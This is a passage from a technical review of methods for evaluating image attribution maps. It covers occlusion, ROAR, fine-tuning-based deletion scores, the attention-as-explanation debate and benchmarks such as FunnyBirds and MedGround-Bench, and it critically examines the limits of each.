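Here N is the number of images, A(xₙ)ₚ is the sum of the attribution map's values inside patch p, and f is the logit of the image's labelled class. Each pair of angle brackets denotes a list of 16 numbers, one per patch, and r is the Spearman correlation between the two lists. Both lists come from the fine-tuned network. An occlusion map with the same patches and fill would score exactly 1, so occlusion is the reference here and isn't among the methods being compared.

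### ROAR and class information leakage

Training on damaged images has its own danger, which also affected an earlier correction called ROAR (*remove and retrain*). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR in 2019 as a version of the incremental-deletion test. The researcher deletes the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, retrains the network on the damaged images, and repeats this at each level of deletion. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly even though the network has been retrained on the damaged images.

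However, the gaps now depend on what is in the picture. Suppose a method marks exactly the pixels of a dog. Deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognise dogs by the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the method poorly even though it found the dog. This problem, in which the shape or position of the mask reveals the label, is called *class information leakage*.

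We can measure the leak with mutual information, I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M|C), where C is the class and M is the mask. H(M) is the average number of bits needed to specify the mask, and H(M|C) is the average number still needed once the class is known. If a data set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the hole is always on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, then H(M) is 1 bit and H(M|C) is 0. The mask therefore carries 1 bit of information about the class, which is enough to identify it every time.

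Hesse and colleagues train with no hole half of the time and with a hole at each of the 16 positions with probability 1/32, so H(M) = 3 bits. These probabilities are the same for cats and dogs, so H(M|C) is also 3 bits and the mutual information is zero. Their proof amounts to this observation, and it holds for any mask chosen without regard to the image and its class. That condition rules out hiding whole objects along their outlines instead of hiding squares, because the outlines depend on the image.

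The single-deletion test can use such masks because it hides every patch in turn, regardless of what the attribution map contains, so one fine-tuned network works for all the methods. ROAR needs a new network for each method at each level of deletion, so testing 23 methods at five levels would require 115 networks. The retrained networks may also use evidence that the original ignored. For example, if the original recognises a dog by its face, a network retrained without faces might recognise it by its paws. Accuracy would then stay high even though the face mattered to the original.

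### What changed after fine-tuning

Hesse and colleagues ran the same test on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on their fine-tuned version. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, "uniform" reference image | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference image | 0.208 | 0.196 |
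| Layer-CAM | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The rankings of methods with and without the correction have a rank correlation of 0.89, so most comparisons give the same result either way. But Grad-CAM and its relatives rank highest on the ordinary network, while integrated gradients ranks first on the fine-tuned network, though only with a "uniform" reference image. The standard version with a zero image still ranks below Grad-CAM, which is surprising because the test also fills its patches with zeros.

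Integrated gradients leads because its score hardly changed, while the three Grad-CAM methods in the table lost about a third of theirs. Hesse and colleagues do not explain the drop. A coarse Grad-CAM map may mainly rank patches by how close they are to the object, and a grey square near the object may disrupt an ordinary network whatever it covers. If so, part of Grad-CAM's earlier lead came from predicting where squares disrupt the network. This would fit the figures, but testing it would take an experiment that separates the effect of the square from that of the missing evidence.

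The lead of 0.019 is small but unlikely to be chance, since ImageNet's evaluation set has 50,000 images. Still, the best score for a method that works on any such network is only about 0.25. Two networks designed to produce their own explanation maps scored higher with those maps. B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314 and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies small pieces of the image separately and combines the results, and it scored so high partly because this structure suits the test.

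The signs of the attributions also affected the scores. Taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients with the uniform reference from 0.255 to 0.125, but raised its score in the incremental-deletion test from 0.198 to 0.273. Hesse and colleagues traced part of this conflict to the usual way of running the incremental test, in which researchers compute one map at the start and use it until nearly the whole image is gone. When they recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed versions of integrated gradients and input times gradient scored best. They suggest that signs matter more while the altered image is still close to the one the map describes. The choice of reference must also contribute to the conflict, because the IDSDS ranks patches by signed drops.

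### Comparing different networks

The IDSDS is also meant to compare how well attribution methods work on different networks. The incremental-deletion test is ill suited to this because its result depends on the size of the scores, and a network can produce more extreme probabilities without using the image differently. The IDSDS uses a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the drops in score.

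Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets deepened from 18 layers to 152, and most methods also scored lower on a wider network. Scores rose when Hesse and colleagues used networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers. For almost all methods, they rose further when the networks also had no bias terms, the constants added to weighted sums. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower best score, which Hesse and colleagues read as evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

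Part of this pattern may have another cause. After fine-tuning, hiding the most damaging patch in each image lowers accuracy by 25.8 percentage points for VGG-16, 23.0 for ResNet-50 and 18.2 for ViT-B/16. A network that loses little accuracy from any one patch probably has more drops near zero. The order of those drops is close to arbitrary, so every method would score lower, however well it described the network. This can't explain the whole pattern, since BagNet-33 loses only 13.2 points and has by far the highest score.

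Hesse and colleagues also report that maps computed from logits score higher than maps computed from probabilities. This is expected, because their reference is made of logit drops. A reference made of probability drops might well have reversed the ranking.

### Stability

Hesse and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other settings and correlated the resulting rankings of methods:

| Change | Rank correlation |
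|---|---|
| Random pixels as the fill, compared with zeros | 0.99 |
| A heavily blurred copy as the fill, compared with zeros | 0.96 |
| 4 patches, compared with 16 | 0.93 |
| 64 patches, compared with 16 | 0.90 |
| Different random seeds for the fine-tuning | at least 0.996 |

The IDSDS ranking changes less with the fill than rankings from uncorrected tests do. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) graded more than 15 attribution methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and fills that included noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and images with some spatial frequencies removed. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, as it did with a vision transformer. But that was an incremental-deletion test, in which the fill eventually covers most of the picture, while the IDSDS never covers more than a sixteenth. Hesse and colleagues do not report how the ranking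 from an *uncorrected* single-deletion test changes with the fill. Some of the stability may therefore come from hiding so little of the picture, and the 0.99 figure may overstate the effect of fine-tuning.

The test doesn't separate most methods well with 64 patches, because ranking 64 is harder than ranking 16 and most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. The corrected score works best on large patches, so we can use it to check whether a map picks out a region a quarter of the image wide that contains a dog's head, but not whether the map finds the eye.

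### Is it still the same network?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the score drops come from a different model from the one being explained. Hesse and colleagues accept that fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour, and they measured how much the two versions differ. They calculated the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the two versions give the correct class, and did the same for their Grad-CAM maps. For scale, they made the same comparisons between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

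| Networks compared | Difference in output | Difference in Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16 before and after fine-tuning | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 and ordinary VGG-16 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

Hesse and colleagues also picked random channels from the last convolutional layer and found the images that activated each one most. These images were more or less the same before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy on intact images hardly changed, going from 76.12% to 76.92% for ResNet-50. They conclude that the fine-tuned networks still use very similar features.

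This is fairly convincing for intact photographs, although a different architecture is an easy standard to beat. A second ResNet-50 trained from a different random initialization would be a stricter one.

The occlusion map, however, depends on how the network responds to occluded photographs, and fine-tuning changed that response considerably, as intended. With the most damaging patch hidden in each image, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 41.94% of images correctly and the fine-tuned one 53.97%. Hiding that patch lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 34.2 points and the fine-tuned network's by 23.0. Hesse and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the occluding square no longer disturbs the network. But a network that often sees dogs without heads may also learn to make more use of paws and tails. In that case, fine-tuning has changed which evidence the network relies on, and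 the smaller drop from hiding the head applies only to the new network. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. Correlating the two networks' occlusion maps for the same images would be more informative, but Hesse and colleagues do not report this.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A researcher who wants to know whether integrated gradients or Grad-CAM usually works better on a ResNet-50 can use the fine-tuned network, because it is a ResNet-50 of normal accuracy and both the maps and the drops come from it. But someone who has to explain the decisions of a particular hospital's classifier needs to explain the original model. Hesse and colleagues propose using the fine-tuned model in place of the original, since it is just as accurate. That is reasonable when the owner agrees and has the training data, but it doesn't help with a model that a company offers only through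 an online service.

### Averaging over plausible patches

*Prediction difference analysis*, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the network untouched. It fills the patch many times with different plausible content and averages the model's outputs. The score drop becomes

f(x) − average of f(x with p replaced by content that fits the visible pixels)

Sarpong and Commey call this average the *conditional value* and contrast it with the average over replacements drawn without regard to the rest of the image. The two are equal only if the features are independent, and neighbouring patches of a photograph are not independent.

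Suppose patch A shows the middle of a dog's back, and covering it with a grey square lowers the logit from 5.0 to 3.0. Replacing it with four plausible patches of fur instead gives logits of 4.9, 5.0, 4.7 and 5.0. The average is 4.9, so the drop is 0.1 rather than 2.0. The smaller figure is a better measure of what the patch adds to the rest of the picture, because anyone could have guessed the fur from its surroundings. But it may be far too low as a measure of whether the model uses the fur, so two researchers could accept both numbers and still disagree about how important A is.

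The averaging also takes more compute. Ten fillings for each of 16 patches require 161 runs of the model, compared with 17 for a grey square. The result also depends on a second model, which has to supply the plausible content.

In Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuning, the position of the hole carries no information about the class, so the network minimises its training error by outputting each class's probability given the visible pixels. In theory, this is an average over all the images that could lie behind the hole, much as in prediction difference analysis. But prediction difference analysis averages the original network's outputs, including its mistakes, while fine-tuning pushes the network towards the correct labels. If the original network relied on the lawn more than the data justified, prediction difference analysis would preserve that fault. Fine-tuning might remove some of it, although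 a person auditing the network would want to see it.

### Weighting by familiarity

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) keep the classifier and the grey square but adjust the scores. They train a separate network that gives every occluded image an *inlier score* s, an estimate of how well the image fits the training data. The network compares the image's features with a typical pattern for each class and takes the closest match. It then rescales the result so that the intact image gets 1 and an entirely grey image gets 0.

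Their method, OCCLUSION+, multiplies the probability for the occluded image by s before subtracting it:

corrected drop = p(x) − s · p(x with p filled)

The right side equals the ordinary drop plus (1 − s) · p(x with p filled). The correction therefore never makes a drop smaller, and it adds the most for the least familiar images. If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the ordinary drop is 0.1. With s = 1 the corrected drop is also 0.1, but with s = 0.5 it is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

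Qiu and colleagues wanted to correct for the fact that networks can be very confident about meaningless images. If the 0.8 is overconfident, the true drop is larger than 0.1, and the correction is right to increase it. But the correction would worsen the problem at the start of this section by giving more importance to a patch that matters only because the square looks odd. The inlier score also mixes up the two effects it should separate, because an image moves away from the typical pattern for "dog" both when it looks strange and when the dog's face is missing.

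The experiments give little support for using OCCLUSION+ as a reference. Qiu and colleagues graded the maps with an incremental-deletion test, where a smaller area under the curve is better. OCCLUSION+ reduced the area from 0.179 to 0.152 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but increased it in the other three combinations of network and data set, in one case from 0.098 to 0.159. It did better in all four on a modified test, but that test multiplies its probabilities by the same inlier score, and in one combination the lead was far smaller than the reported spread. In a study with 39 participants, people clearly preferred the OCCLUSION+ maps. However, the images were chosen from those where the two maps visibly differed, and a preference for a map is not evidence that the network uses what the map highlights.

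Training the additional network on ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors. Unlike fine-tuning, this approach leaves the classifier unchanged. Multiplying the whole drop by s would at least reduce the influence of unfamiliar images, but it would still give a low value to any patch whose removal takes away most of what makes the image typical of its class.

### Corrections in work from 2025 and 2026

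Many recent papers still test attribution maps on unmodified networks. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (ICLR 2025) explains that retraining a model for the evaluation is slow, while altering the input works on a single image and leaves the model unchanged. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods for vision transformers on publicly released networks by deleting pixels from the least to the most important and tracking the probability of the target class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does the same until 90% of the pixels are gone. Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuning would not fix such a test, because a network fine-tuned with one patch in 16 missing has not been trained on images with 90% of their pixels missing.

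The remedies in these tests concern what replaces the deleted pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also uses ROAD, a successor to ROAR that needs no retraining and replaces each deleted pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports results for zeros and blur separately, arguing that agreement between the two is more informative than either alone. But two fills can agree because both produce unfamiliar images, and the paper notes that blurring also changes the data distribution.

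*DECAF* (You, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks at more than the final score drop. Its attribution method starts from an uninformative image and gradually reveals two pictures side by side, the original and a copy that lacks one patch. At each stage it records the difference between the model's scores for the two, then sorts these differences by whether they agree with the final one, oppose it, or occur where the final one is negligible. The paper reports that short versions of the procedure outperform the general-purpose attribution methods in its ImageNet comparison. If the two scores differ while the pictures are partly hidden but end up almost equal, unfamiliar images may be the cause. The paper cautions, however, that the method alone cannot distinguish this from other causes, such as an input close to the boundary between two classes. The final difference is still f(x) − f(x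 with p filled), so DECAF inherits any error that the fill introduces into that drop.

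## The case against validating one explanation method with another

Fine-tuning the network or choosing a better fill improves the occlusion map, but judging other methods against it still requires assuming that their maps ought to match it. Some researchers reject this assumption because they consider an occlusion map one more explanation that needs checking. In their view, agreement or disagreement with it does not show whether another method is right.

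In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, one of which covers comparisons with another explanation method. In the review's online catalogue, the German research centre DFKI lists SHAP as a common reference and says that researchers treat occlusion as a "proxy ground truth", citing the Grad-CAM paper. DFKI also repeats a warning from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that when one method is used to validate another, any bias or assumption they share goes unnoticed, so the result is limited evidence that either is correct.

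### Two right answers that disagree

Suppose a small attention model cuts an image into three patches. It computes a weight and a value for each patch, multiplies the two, and adds up the products to get the score. Hiding a patch sets its value to 0 and, to keep the example simple, doesn't change the weights.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
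| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Attention ranks the patches A, B, C, and the score drops rank them B, C, A. The rank correlation is −0.5, but both maps are correct. Patch A receives 60% of the attention weight, and hiding it leaves the score at 2.2. In a chest X-ray, A might be the corner of the lung where fluid would collect if the patient had any. The maps disagree because attention shows where the model draws its information from, while occlusion shows how much the score drops when a patch is hidden.

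This defence works only if the method's users do not claim that it measures the effect of removal. Saying that hiding A would change the answer is a claim about score drops, and the last column shows that it is false. The defence does not work for input times gradient, because that method is meant to estimate the drop.

### Wrong answers that agree

A crow classifier might compute its score from two patches, A and B, as 4(1 − a) + b, where a and b are the brightness of each patch from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a photograph where A shows a black crow and B shows white sky, a = 0 and b = 1, so the score is 5.

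Occlusion with a black fill gives a score drop of 0 for A, which is already black, and 1 for B. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives the same values, since A does not change between the reference and the photograph. LIME and SHAP with a black fill do too. The four methods agree because each compares the photograph with black. From these results, a reader would conclude that the model recognises crows by the sky, but with a white fill, hiding A lowers the score by 4 and hiding B does nothing.

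*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) reports a similar result for a network that recognises faults in the mains supply from voltage recordings. To make the occlusion map, the researchers replaced one cycle of the waveform at a time with zeros. They generated the test signals themselves, so they knew where each fault was. The fault contained 58% of the map's total importance for a sag, in which the voltage falls part of the way, but only 34% for an interruption. Chen and colleagues explain that the voltage in an interruption is already close to zero, so replacing it with zeros hardly changes the signal. If LIME and KernelSHAP also filled with zeros, they would have the same problem, and their agreement with occlusion would hide it.

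### The dispute over attention

Researchers who work on language models had this argument in 2019. Many were presenting attention weights as explanations, for example by highlighting the words of a film review that received the most attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified.

Their first experiment compared the attention weights with gradient-based measures of a word's importance and with the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when the word is missing. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to words instead of patches, so this was an early single-deletion test of attention. The attention weights were often uncorrelated with the gradient-based measures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), which reviews the experiments, reports no consistent correlation with either type of measure.

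In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. They shuffled the weights. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same, and they often found them. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can hardly be the reason for it.

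Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation. They objected in particular to the second experiment. A trained network computes its attention weights from the input text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen the substitute weights freely, so they might be weights that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not rule out the first. They proposed four tests, including one that trains a complete model to reach the same predictions with different attention.

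Neither side treated the reference scores as ground truth. Jain and Wallace wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that gradients and leave-one-out scores are insufficient for interpreting a network, but that they measure the importance of single features "with known semantics". The case for occlusion is essentially the same, since one knows what a drop in score means even if it isn't the whole explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized that paper in *Attention is not not Explanation*, still call the two measures "well-grounded" and note that they correlate well with each other.

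That last observation is weaker support than it seems, because both measures change one word at a time and could agree while missing evidence that depends on two words together. In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients omit any effect a word has by shifting attention to or from other words. Deleting the word and rerunning the model can include this effect. A low correlation between attention and the gradient may therefore reflect this omission.

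The first experiment still supports the conclusion that removing a highlighted word does not necessarily change the output. It does not show that attention weights carry no information about the model.

### Disagreement between methods

Disagreement between explanation methods extends beyond attention. In "The Disagreement Problem", first circulated in 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared popular attribution methods on the same models and inputs and found that they often disagreed. They also interviewed data scientists who used the methods. The data scientists had no principled way of choosing between conflicting explanations, so they relied on rules of thumb such as trusting a favourite method.

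Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement in several ways, because users often care only about the top few features. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. In the earlier four-patch example, the orders A, C, B, D and A, B, C, D had a rank correlation of 0.8, but they share only one of their top two patches, so their agreement by this measure is 50%.

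If methods normally disagree, the choice of reference decides which of them fail. Neely and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Order in the Court*, a follow-up to the attention dispute. They compared attention-based explanations with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on several language tasks. In most cases, no two methods agreed, so attention and any other method would each have failed if the other had been the reference. They concluded that rank correlation with another method does not measure an explanation's quality.

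A little arithmetic shows how loose the connection can be. Suppose that a correct ranking exists, and that an occlusion map and a second map each have a rank correlation of 0.7 with it. Their correlation with each other can then lie anywhere between

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

or from −0.02 to 1. (With few patches, not every value in this range is possible.) Two fairly good maps can therefore be unrelated to each other. They can also be identical, if they make the same mistakes.

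The objection is strongest against references that researchers choose by habit. Occlusion has a better claim than attention to serve as a reference, because its numbers are effects that anyone can measure again. Neely and colleagues' results leave that advantage intact, but they show that we cannot infer it from agreement between methods.

### Are deletion scores circular?

Occlusion's critics also argue that the evaluation is circular, because grading methods by deleting parts of the input unfairly favors a method that works the same way. This is true by construction for the single-deletion test, since occlusion with the same settings matches the reference perfectly. The incremental-deletion test removes patches cumulatively, so it doesn't guarantee occlusion a perfect match.

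Chen and colleagues compared occlusion with LIME and KernelSHAP on 300 of their voltage signals. They scored each method by incremental deletion and by its reverse, insertion, which starts from a blank signal and restores the most important parts first. Each score is the area under a curve of the model's probability for the correct class. The last column shows the rank correlation between a method's values and the drops from hiding each window alone.

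| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with single drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

Chen and colleagues write that the occlusion-based methods "dominate on faithfulness". Their own Bayesian variant, which averages occlusion maps over many versions of the network, has the best deletion and insertion scores. But plain occlusion is level with LIME on both, and it beats KernelSHAP on deletion but trails it slightly on insertion. It is far ahead only in the last column, which is a single-deletion test. That gap shows that LIME and KernelSHAP are poor guides to the effect of removing one cycle of the signal. It can't show that occlusion is the better explanation, because the reference consists of occlusion's own measurements.

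Oddly, occlusion scores only 0.220 against those measurements. Chen and colleagues averaged the drops from overlapping windows and took absolute values before grading the maps, which probably explains part of the low score. Small processing choices can evidently remove most of the advantage expected if the circularity charge is right.

On photographs, occlusion has no general advantage in cumulative tests either. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* covers 11 methods, using 5,000 ImageNet images for each of three networks:

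| Network | Occlusion's place on deletion | Occlusion's average rank over six scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7th | 5.33 |
| ViT-Base | 11th | 7.17 |
| CLIP | 10th | 6.83 |

Occlusion comes last on ViT-Base, so deletion scores do not automatically favour deletion methods. One likely reason for its low rank is that the benchmark's occlusion maps used squares of 10 by 10 pixels, whereas most of the other methods rank individual pixels. Occlusion also measures each square with the rest of the photograph intact, while most steps of a deletion test remove pixels from a photograph that is already missing many of them.

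The average ranks are harder to interpret. Two of the six scores have identical values in every row, so the averages count the same result twice. Occlusion ranked second on that result for ResNet-50, and counting it only once would worsen occlusion's average rank from 5.33 to 6.00. The results also vary by data set. On small medical images, again with ResNet-50, occlusion had the best average rank of all 11 methods for skin lesions and for breast ultrasound, and the worst for one set of abdominal scans. "Mid-table" fairly summarizes the ImageNet results, but we can't use it to predict how occlusion would do on a new task.

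The objection is harder to answer when it is extended to faithfulness metrics in general. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) brings ten common faithfulness metrics into one framework, and all ten depend on how the model's output changes when parts of the input are missing. A map that shows something else, such as where attention goes, can't be expected to score well on any of them. Because the ten metrics share this dependence, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

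One can reply that this is what faithfulness means, because a model uses a patch if its output would be different without it. Guo and colleagues even treat the map that does best on all ten metrics as a substitute for ground truth. Their proof assumes that such a map exists, but sometimes none does. Suppose that hiding A lowers the score more than hiding B, but that hiding A and C together lowers it less than hiding B and C. The first fact requires A's value to be larger than B's. The second requires A's value plus C's to be smaller than B's plus C's, which would make A's value smaller than B's, so no map can satisfy both. Even someone who accepts removal as the definition of importance may therefore have to decide which removals count.

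### Birds with removable parts

If no existing method can serve as the standard, one alternative is to make images whose relevant parts are known in advance. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, who later devised the in-domain single-deletion score, did this in *FunnyBirds* (2023). Their data set contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The drawing program can redraw a bird without its beak and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is already trained on images like these.

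Hesse and colleagues know exactly which parts distinguish one species from another, but not which parts a particular network uses. If a species has both a unique beak and a unique tail, one network could rely on the beak and another on the tail, and both would be right every time. To find out which parts a network relies on, they run a single-deletion test that removes parts of the bird instead of patches. These deletions are much cleaner than grey squares, but they won't satisfy a critic who objects to removal itself.

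FunnyBirds also has tests that rely less on the reference, such as checking whether a method gives importance to background objects that have no effect on the output. Its main limit is that a cartoon bird with five clearly separate parts is much simpler than a photograph, so a method that does well on it could still fail on fur, shadows or a tumour with blurred edges.

### MedGround-Bench

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for known evidence in real images instead. They started with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and asked six models whether a given finding was present. A case entered their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, only if it passed three checks:

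1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer flipped after RadEdit, a program that edits X-rays, had repainted the box without the abnormality.
3. Its answer stayed the same after RadEdit had repainted the area outside the box.

Between 1.4% and about 20% of the cases were kept, depending on the model and the data set. Many of the rejected cases had correct answers, so an expert's box alone is a poor guide to what the model used. This result is useful even to readers who reject the rest of the benchmark.

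Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods, with occlusion as one of the contestants. They turned each map into boxes by keeping its highest values, and measured the overlap with the expert's box as the shared area divided by the combined area. In a second run, they chose the cut-off separately for each method and model, using 144 other questions. These are the average overlaps for cases in which the model answered directly:

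| Method | Fixed cut-off | Tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Single attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% |

Occlusion was clearly ahead with the fixed cut-off, but tuning the cut-off removed the lead, so most of the lead came from how the maps were converted to boxes. A useless map can also get a high overlap score. In one of the three data sets, the experts' boxes were so large that a method combining attention with gradients scored 39% by marking nearly the entire image, compared with 22% for occlusion. Occlusion had the highest precision (the share of the marked area that lies inside the experts' box) of the existing methods in all three data sets, but it missed much of the box.

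MedFocus, the new method that Xiong and colleagues propose, had the highest average overlap, 37.9%. It is a form of occlusion that blacks out anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the region whose loss most reduces the probability of the model's answer. This again raises the concern of circularity, since the benchmark admits only cases in which an edit to the box changed the answer. But a variant of MedFocus that made its edits with RadEdit, the program used for the benchmark, scored 32.3%, lower than the version that blacks regions out, so a shared editing program is a poor explanation for the high score. MedFocus may have gained more from its regions, which come from one of the data sets that supply the experts' boxes.

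Xiong and colleagues point out that their checks show the box is necessary for the answer, but that the model may also use other evidence. A map that correctly marks this other evidence loses points. The third check does not fully rule out such evidence, because RadEdit repaints the surroundings without abnormalities and may leave in place normal anatomy that the model uses for comparison. The benchmark also contains only correct answers, so it cannot show which method best explains a mistake, which a doctor would often want to know.

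### Randomising the network

Another kind of check alters the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and made a new attribution map at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the network should change. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels.

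Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the upper layers were randomized, although those layers contribute much to distinguishing classes. Guided Grad-CAM also had the highest correlation with occlusion in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Readers could not have learned from that comparison that Guided Grad-CAM's maps depend so little on the upper layers.

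Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned these results in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that the images and the task can keep two maps similar even when the method responds properly to the network. For example, if the images are white handwritten digits on black, any method that multiplies by the pixel's brightness gives zero to the whole background, whether the weights are trained or random. The two maps look alike because both contain the digit's outline. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the earlier results may have come from the choice of task.

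Even a clear pass on the weight-randomization test proves little about whether an occlusion map ranks patches correctly. Occlusion should pass easily, because each value in its map is the difference between two network outputs, and randomizing the weights changes those outputs. But a map with the ranking reversed, so that the least important patch came first, would change just as much and pass just as easily.

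## Does the score drop come from lost evidence or from an unfamiliar image?

All three views accept that hiding patch A lowered the logit from 5.0 to 3.0. They disagree about how much of the fall came from the lost evidence and how much from the square. Suppose the logit would be 3.8 if the model could simply leave A out of account. The score drop then has two parts:

f(x) − f(x with p filled) = [f(x) − f(x without p)] + [f(x without p) − f(x with p filled)]

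2.0 = 1.2 + 0.8

The first bracket is the effect of the lost evidence, and the second is the effect of the fill. Occlusion measures only their sum. Separating them requires f(x without p), which most image classifiers can't compute because no pixel value marks a pixel as missing.

### How a fill can act as evidence

Data sets of handwritten digits often show white ink on black. A 5 differs from a 6 mainly at the lower left, where the 6 closes its loop and the 5 leaves a gap. A pale grey square over that gap covers no ink but partly closes the loop, so the score for "5" may well fall. A black square there leaves the image unchanged. The gap is arguably real evidence for a 5, but the grey square lowers the score by adding a mark that resembles ink, and the size of the drop depends on the shade of grey.

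In a chest X-ray, air looks dark and fluid looks pale. A black square over the lung may therefore resemble air that has leaked into the chest, and a white one may resemble fluid, so neither colour is neutral for a model that detects those conditions.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give an example from aerial imagery. Their classifier gave one scene a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". After a black rectangle covered some of the farmland, the probability rose to 0.99. The score drop is −0.09, so an occlusion map would count the covered farmland as evidence *against* that class. With most of the picture black, the probability was still 0.38.

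Klotz and colleagues attribute the result partly to the size of the patch. The fields were larger than the rectangle, so plenty of farmland remained visible, which explains why the score did not fall but not why it rose. The black fill may itself have counted in favour of the label, or the covered piece may have been untypical farmland. Klotz and colleagues also point out that many remote-sensing images include bands outside visible light. A zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning, and a near-infrared band always receives some radiation, so filling with zeros gives the model readings that a working sensor would rarely produce.

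### Crosswords and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how common the problem is across 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They use *missingness bias* for the distortion caused by using substitute pixels to imitate a missing region. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and tracked how a ResNet-50's predictions changed as they blacked out more and more patches.

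When half of the patches were black, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few labels, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For a picture of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which regions were missing. Lost evidence might lead the network to predict another sea creature, but it can't explain a label like "crossword", so the network must be responding to the black squares.

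The predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues started by removing the least salient patches, which mostly show background. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were barely related in meaning to the original ones, as measured with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Filling the patches with the average colour of the data, a random colour or random pixels gave much the same results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs, so the blur had also removed less of the evidence.

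These results apply more directly to the incremental-deletion test than to occlusion maps, which hide one patch at a time. A photograph with one small black square looks much less like a crossword than one with a hundred. The bias was also weaker for very large patches. But a single square may still distort the model's prediction, which would explain part of the accuracy that Hesse and colleagues' ResNet-50 regained through fine-tuning.

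Jain and colleagues show that the bias can undermine a comparison of methods. They used four rankings of the patches and, for each, blacked out the top patches in the images given to the ResNet-50. Three rankings came from LIME, applied to this network, to the same architecture trained with a different random seed, and to a vision transformer. The fourth was random. The ResNet-50's predictions changed at roughly the same rate with all four rankings, so the test did not distinguish an explanation of the right network from a random order.

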